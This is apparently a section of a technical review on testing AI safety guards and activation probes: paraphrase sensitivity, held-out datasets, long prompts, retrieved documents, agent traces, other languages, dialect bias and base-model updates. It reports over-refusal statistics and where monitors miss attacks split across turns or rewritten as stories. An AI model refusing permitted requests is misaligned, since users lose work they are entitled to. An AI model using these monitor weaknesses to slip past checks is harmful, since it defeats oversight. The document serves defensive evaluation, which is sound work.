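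Needless refusals vary with wording too. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes a test with 200 requests on sexual matters, each after an introduction in which the user claims to be a lawyer. The model Apertus refused 34 requests with one version of this introduction and 57 with another matched in length and style, so at least 23 requests got a different response. A Llama model refused 11 and 12, but these could be largely different requests, so a developer has to compare the responses request by request.

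The test must also change only the wording. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), several models refused more often when the prompt did not insist on an answer. Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time in a task about judging offensive text. This finding is useful for understanding prompts, but insisting on an answer also slightly changes the task.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tried to measure directly how inconsistent refusals are. They started with 2,000 requests that look risky but should be harmless, and had a program write five variants of each. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They calculated a confusion score from differences in the tokens, the model's probabilities and its perplexity. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's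 refusals scored above the researchers' threshold for confusion, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

This contrast overstates the difference, because the average confusion scores were 0.74 and 0.67, and most of the gap depends on where the threshold lies between them. The check for equal meaning was also loose. It accepted any variant whose sentence vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original, a level that two requests for different things can reach if they are on the same topic. The study still supports the simpler point that two models with the same refusal rate may differ in how consistently they refuse.

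None of these experiments tested a guard and a safety-trained model on the same paraphrases, so they can't show which depends more on wording. A developer can find out for a particular product by sending the same set of reworded requests to the base model alone and to the base model with its guard. The most important requests to examine are those that get through both setups in some wordings.

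## Testing a component on new kinds of input

Besides new wording, a component in use has to handle much longer prompts, text from new sources, other languages and updated versions of the base model. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and the inputs in use a *distribution shift*. A component can work well under one shift and fail under another, so developers have to test each one separately.

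### Holding out whole datasets

Developers usually set aside a random part of their examples for testing, so the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples. This can make the test far too easy. If all the harmless examples are office emails and all the harmful ones come from a list of jailbreaks, a classifier can get nearly every test item right just by recognising emails.

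Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much worse a probe performs on datasets it wasn't trained on. Fomin, who works for the AI security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. They include ordinary prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in emails, documents or other data that an agent reads. A linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 when its training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin tested it on each dataset in turn after training it on the others. This means that the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the probe ranked the harmless prompt as more harmful rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

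In 11 of the datasets, every prompt had the same label, so the probe could label those prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A second classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But the probe also lost accuracy on held-out datasets that contained both labels.

The AUC may exaggerate the drop a little. A dataset with only one label has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets. Each dataset's scores came from a different probe, and a score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Accuracy on single datasets doesn't have this problem, and on six datasets it was 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points lower when Fomin held out the whole dataset than when Fomin used the official test portion.

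A developer can use the same procedure for languages, lengths or formats:

1. Sort the examples into groups by the property that may change in use.
2. Leave one whole group out of training.
3. Pick the threshold without that group as well.
4. Measure misses and false alarms on the group left out.
5. Repeat this for every group, and report the worst result along with the average.

The final component can still learn from all the groups. Holding groups out gives a better estimate of how the component will do on an unfamiliar group, but it doesn't solve the problem. The standard remedies that Fomin tried, such as giving some training examples more weight, didn't solve it either.

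It is useful to test a guard on new prompts as well as public ones, because the public ones may be in its training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that the accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. Because the sample of new prompts is small, the second figure has a margin of error of about 8 points.

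### Long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on very long prompts made by surrounding a request with entire codebases. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

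The simplest probe scores each token as Anthropic's linear probe does, but averages the scores over the whole prompt instead of over about 16 tokens. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that score 6 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 2.5, which the sigmoid function turns into a 92% probability of harm. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens with the same passage, the additional harmless tokens lower the average to −0.965, which gives a 28% probability.

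An *attention probe* learns how much weight to give each token, but this helps less as the prompt gets longer. If it gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the 50 harmful tokens get 99% of the total weight in the short prompt, 33% in the one with 10,000 tokens, and less than 1% in one with 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues' solution is to calculate the weighted average only within a sliding window of $w = 10$ tokens and keep the highest value:

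$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. A window that lies inside the harmful passage now scores 6 however long the prompt is. The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team prompted to judge the same inputs.

| Detector | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks spread over a conversation missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
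|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| Attention probe with rolling window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Maximum-based probe | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 38.52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

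Training on long prompts worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. The cost would probably be much lower for a developer whose longest prompts have 20,000 tokens. The rolling window achieved nearly the same result without long training prompts. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 231 long harmful prompts, so the difference between 3.03% and 1.34% is only about four prompts and could be chance.

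The maximum-based probe in the table has the opposite problem. It has 20 sets of learned weights and adds up the highest score that any single token gets from each set. As with HaloGuard's windows, a longer prompt gives more chances for a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, false alarms would occur on 0.01% of 100-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token prompts.

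Part of the 82.14% may be due to the threshold, though, because the team picked all thresholds on short prompts. A developer could set a more suitable threshold with just a few hundred long harmless prompts. That would take far fewer resources than training on long prompts, but the probe might then miss some of the attacks it now catches.

Fixing the length problem did little for the other shifts. The rolling-window probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over 40% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at both. When the team sent it the 8% of cases the probe was least certain about, the overall error was lower than for either alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since used the findings for probes that protect Gemini in production.

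### Retrieved documents

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer and add the results to the prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A guard that checks the full prompt then has to judge the user's question together with the retrieved text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding harmless documents changes the guard's judgment.

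One study took 6,795 harmful questions and added the five best-matching Wikipedia passages to each. Three versions of Llama Guard and the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had not built as guards, judged every question with and without the passages. Adding the passages changed the verdict for 10.9% of the questions on average, ranging from about 3% to 24%. Of these changes, 72% were from right to wrong, and the share of harmful questions that the five models missed rose by 7.3 percentage points.

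The 72% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the documents make guards more lenient. All the questions were harmful, and if a guard that judges 90% of them correctly flipped its verdicts at random, 90% of the flips would go from right to wrong. The increase in misses is a better measure of the practical damage.

To test output guards, She et al. kept the question and answer the same and changed only whether the guard also saw the passages. On average, 8.4% of the verdicts flipped. The answers had no safety labels, so the team labelled 150 of the flips by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

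A guard's stability on questions was a poor predictor of its stability on answers. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the five guards on questions but the most stable of the Llama Guard models on answers. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable on questions and the least stable on answers, where about 15% of its verdicts flipped.

A single passage caused most of the flips, and adding more made little difference. So dilution, which explains the failures of averaging probes, is probably not the main cause here. Random passages affected most output guards slightly less than relevant ones, perhaps because a guard can more easily ignore text on another subject.

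The team tried letting the guard reason for longer and adding an instruction that told it about the context, but both helped only a little. A developer may do better to have the guard check the user's question before the search adds anything to it. The retrieved documents would then need their own check, because they could contain prompt injections.

### Agent traces and written policies

A user may directly ask an agent to leak customer data, but a leak may also be visible only in the agent's *trace*, the record of its steps, tool calls and results. For example, the trace might show a database query followed by an email to an outside address. Most guards were trained on prompts and answers, and they can fail completely on traces.

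Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tried to fix this by training a guard on the same cases in several formats. They chose 1,000 prompts and answers from publicly available safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, agent traces and multi-agent traces. They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on the originals and the rewritten versions.

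Besides the usual loss for wrong labels, the training includes a *contrastive* loss that pulls different versions of a case together inside the network. For a version $i$ and another version $p$ of the same case with the same label, it is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_a e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

Here $z$ is a vector of length 1 that represents an input, $a$ runs over the other inputs in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. Suppose there is only one other input besides $p$, and $\tau = 0.1$. If $z_i$ has a similarity of 0.9 with $p$ and 0.5 with the other input, the loss is 0.02. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is 4.02.

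A third part of the loss corrects the guard's confidence, penalizing overconfidence more than underconfidence. Accurate confidence matters when the guard passes uncertain cases to a human. If the guard is 90% confident about a group of verdicts but only 60% of them are right, the gap is 30 points, and many of its mistakes will never reach a reviewer. Across the three tests below, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 43 points to 8.

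The table gives F1 scores out of 100. ATBench contains agent traces in a format that was not in the training data. The other two tests require the guard to apply a written policy.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| The same guard, fine-tuned on the new data with the usual loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
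| UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG-4B, built for agent traces | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B, built for policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

UniGuard scored 45 points higher on average than the guard it started from. Fine-tuning on the new data with the ordinary loss gave 32 of those points, so a developer could get most of the benefit just by adding examples in the right formats. On eight tests with ordinary prompts and answers, UniGuard lost only 0.35 points on average.

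The scores don't fully show how well UniGuard works. If half of the traces in a test are unsafe, a guard that flags every one of them has an F1 score of 67, so a developer needs to see the misses and false alarms separately before relying on a score in this range. The formats were also less new than the term "unseen interface" suggests, because UniGuard had trained on other agent traces. Pham and colleagues make their claim only for new formats, not for new tools or new kinds of harm.

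### Datasets with different labels

Even among ordinary prompts, a guard usually does worse on a dataset it hasn't trained on. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard based on Llama 3.1 8B that is meant to do better on such datasets. It writes out its reasoning before it decides. For the embezzlement question, it would first write an argument that the user has a harmless reason for asking, then one that the user wants to steal, and finally compare the two.

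The team trained one version on each of three datasets and tested each version on all three. The table gives F1 scores, with results on the training dataset's test set in bold.

| Trained on | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AEGIS2.0 | **87.2** | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.9 | **89.1** | 68.0 |
| ToxicChat | 78.9 | 73.4 | **82.3** |

In five of the six unfamiliar combinations, ARBITER did better than every other guard in the comparison that had trained on the same dataset. Its average still fell from 86.2 on familiar data to 76.4 on unfamiliar data. Islam and Surdeanu's earlier guard, which has 304 million parameters and gives its verdict without reasoning, fell from 84.6 to 73.0.

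ARBITER's reasoning seems to contribute little. Islam and colleagues also trained the same Llama model to give its verdict directly, with an ordinary loss, and it averaged 75.3 on unfamiliar data, compared with 76.8 for ARBITER in the same experiment. When both were trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat, the direct model scored 3 points higher than ARBITER. A developer has to weigh ARBITER's average advantage of 1.5 points against the time it needs to write two arguments and a comparison for every prompt.

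Better training can't fix all of the drop, because the datasets define harm differently. ToxicChat labels toxic language in conversations, while AEGIS2.0 covers a wider range of risks. Even a guard that applied one dataset's definition perfectly would be marked wrong on some examples from the other. A developer should therefore relabel a sample of the errors under the policy the product will use before concluding that the guard is at fault.

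### Other languages

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tested their guards for agents in five languages besides English. For the six guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the verdict changed more often than with the placebo, by 0.8 percentage points in French, 1.3 in German, 2.5 in Turkish, 2.8 in Swahili and 3.2 in Amharic. The increase was generally larger for languages with less text available for training. Amharic is the only one of the five with a non-Latin script, so its result could be due to the script instead.

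These averages are small, but the guards differed. Seven raised significantly more false alarms in Turkish, five in German and none in French. TS-Guard, a guard for agents, changed 9.3% of its verdicts in Turkish, and about half of that remained after subtracting the placebo. The smallest Nemotron model changed about 11% in Swahili and Amharic, before subtracting the placebo.

A low false positive rate in a language can also mean that the guard rarely flags anything in that language. In tests for *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the guard ShieldGemma-27B flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English, 4% in Arabic and none in Igbo. A guard that never flags anything in Igbo has no false positives there, but only because it doesn't protect Igbo speakers at all. The benchmark *BabelSafe* (2026) avoids rewarding this by highlighting the best false positive rates only among guards that catch at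 least half of the harmful prompts.

Good results in English don't guarantee good results in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages with policies that reflect local cultures, found that all the model families it tested scored highest in English. In English, gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 score of 97.3, so a developer who tested only that language would think the task was nearly solved.

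Few developers can collect examples in every language. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard for 100 languages that was trained on only 13. Its developers grouped similar languages, chose one or two from each group that had plenty of available text, and translated the training data into those. To find out whether the guard works in a language outside the 13, a developer has to test it in that language. Speakers of the language should write some of the test prompts, because translated English prompts contain few local insults, slang terms and topics.

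### Dialects and false alarms

Filters can also treat varieties of one language differently. The best-known evidence concerns African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the early studies. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that tweets in this dialect were more often labelled toxic in common hate speech datasets, and that models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and found a bias against the dialect in all five.

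Part of the problem was in the labels. When Sap and colleagues told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers called fewer of these tweets offensive. A filter trained on the original labels learns their mistakes, and a random test set from the same data can't reveal them because its labels contain the same mistakes.

As with Fable's safeguards, an overall false-alarm rate can hide a higher rate for one group. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 harmless messages, 100 of them in the dialect, and wrongly flags 4% of the messages in the dialect and 2% of the others. That makes 4 false alarms in the dialect and 18 among the other messages, for an overall rate of 2.2%. A developer therefore has to calculate the rate for each group separately, using labels from people who know the dialect.

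Recent evidence supports this, though much of it doesn't come from tests of safety filters. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examined models that detect emotions in text. One of them, SpanEmo, had a false positive rate of 25% on texts with few features of African American English and 60% on texts with many. The strongest models in the study wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in the dialect, and joy less often. A harm filter that treats anger as a warning sign could make the same mistake.

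Retraining the base model instead of attaching a filter doesn't avoid the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that filters for pretraining data remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major collections. It also cites evidence that reward models tend to rate texts in the dialect lower. Welbl and colleagues had similarly found in earlier work that strict filtering of training data affected dialects unequally.

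### A changed base model

A probe can also stop working when the developer updates the base model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models in up to 12 ways, and applied the old probes to the new activations. The updates included *quantisation*, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, and fine-tuning with LoRA.

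| Update | Probes that lost at least 0.05 in AUC | Probes with an AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quantisation | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, stored separately | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation usually did the probes little harm, while fine-tuning ruined many of them. The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for private information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% of those for harmful requests and 8% of those that separate harmful requests from harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

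These percentages count every probe at six layers, including some that a developer might not choose, and they come from only two fairly small models. They show that fine-tuning is a serious risk to probes, but they don't measure the risk for a particular product.

The repair was easy. Probes that Duan retrained on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the information was still there but in a slightly different direction. Duan also tried realigning the new activations with the old ones, which, unlike retraining, needs no labelled examples. In a separate test, this repaired all 111 damaged cases.

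A probe's false positive rate can also rise without any change in its AUC. Suppose its scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. The false positive rate is then 0.13%. If an update adds 1 to every score, harmful and harmless alike, the order of the prompts stays the same, so the AUC does too. But the false positive rate rises to 2.3%, about 17 times as high.

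*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines this kind of shift by comparing false positive rates at a fixed threshold before and after an update. With the same amount of training, fine-tuning for safety changed these rates more than general fine-tuning did. For a developer who combines both approaches, a new round of safety training may therefore disrupt the probe that is meant to back it up. Not every update does this much damage. The false positive rate stayed within a factor of two when the base model changed from the plain Qwen2.5-7B to the instruction-tuned version.

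After each update, a developer can run the old probe on a fixed set of harmless prompts and reset the threshold if the false positive rate has changed. This requires no new harmful examples, but checking for misses requires them.

Duan's results cover only linear probes. Apple's side networks and steering vectors also depend on the base model's activations, so they may need similar repairs, but they could be more or less sensitive than a probe. A guard that reads only text classifies the same text the same way even if the base model changes. But an updated model may write different answers, and She and colleagues found that the effect of retrieved documents on output guards depended on which model had written the answer. A developer should therefore test an output guard on new answers from the updated model, not saved answers from the old one.
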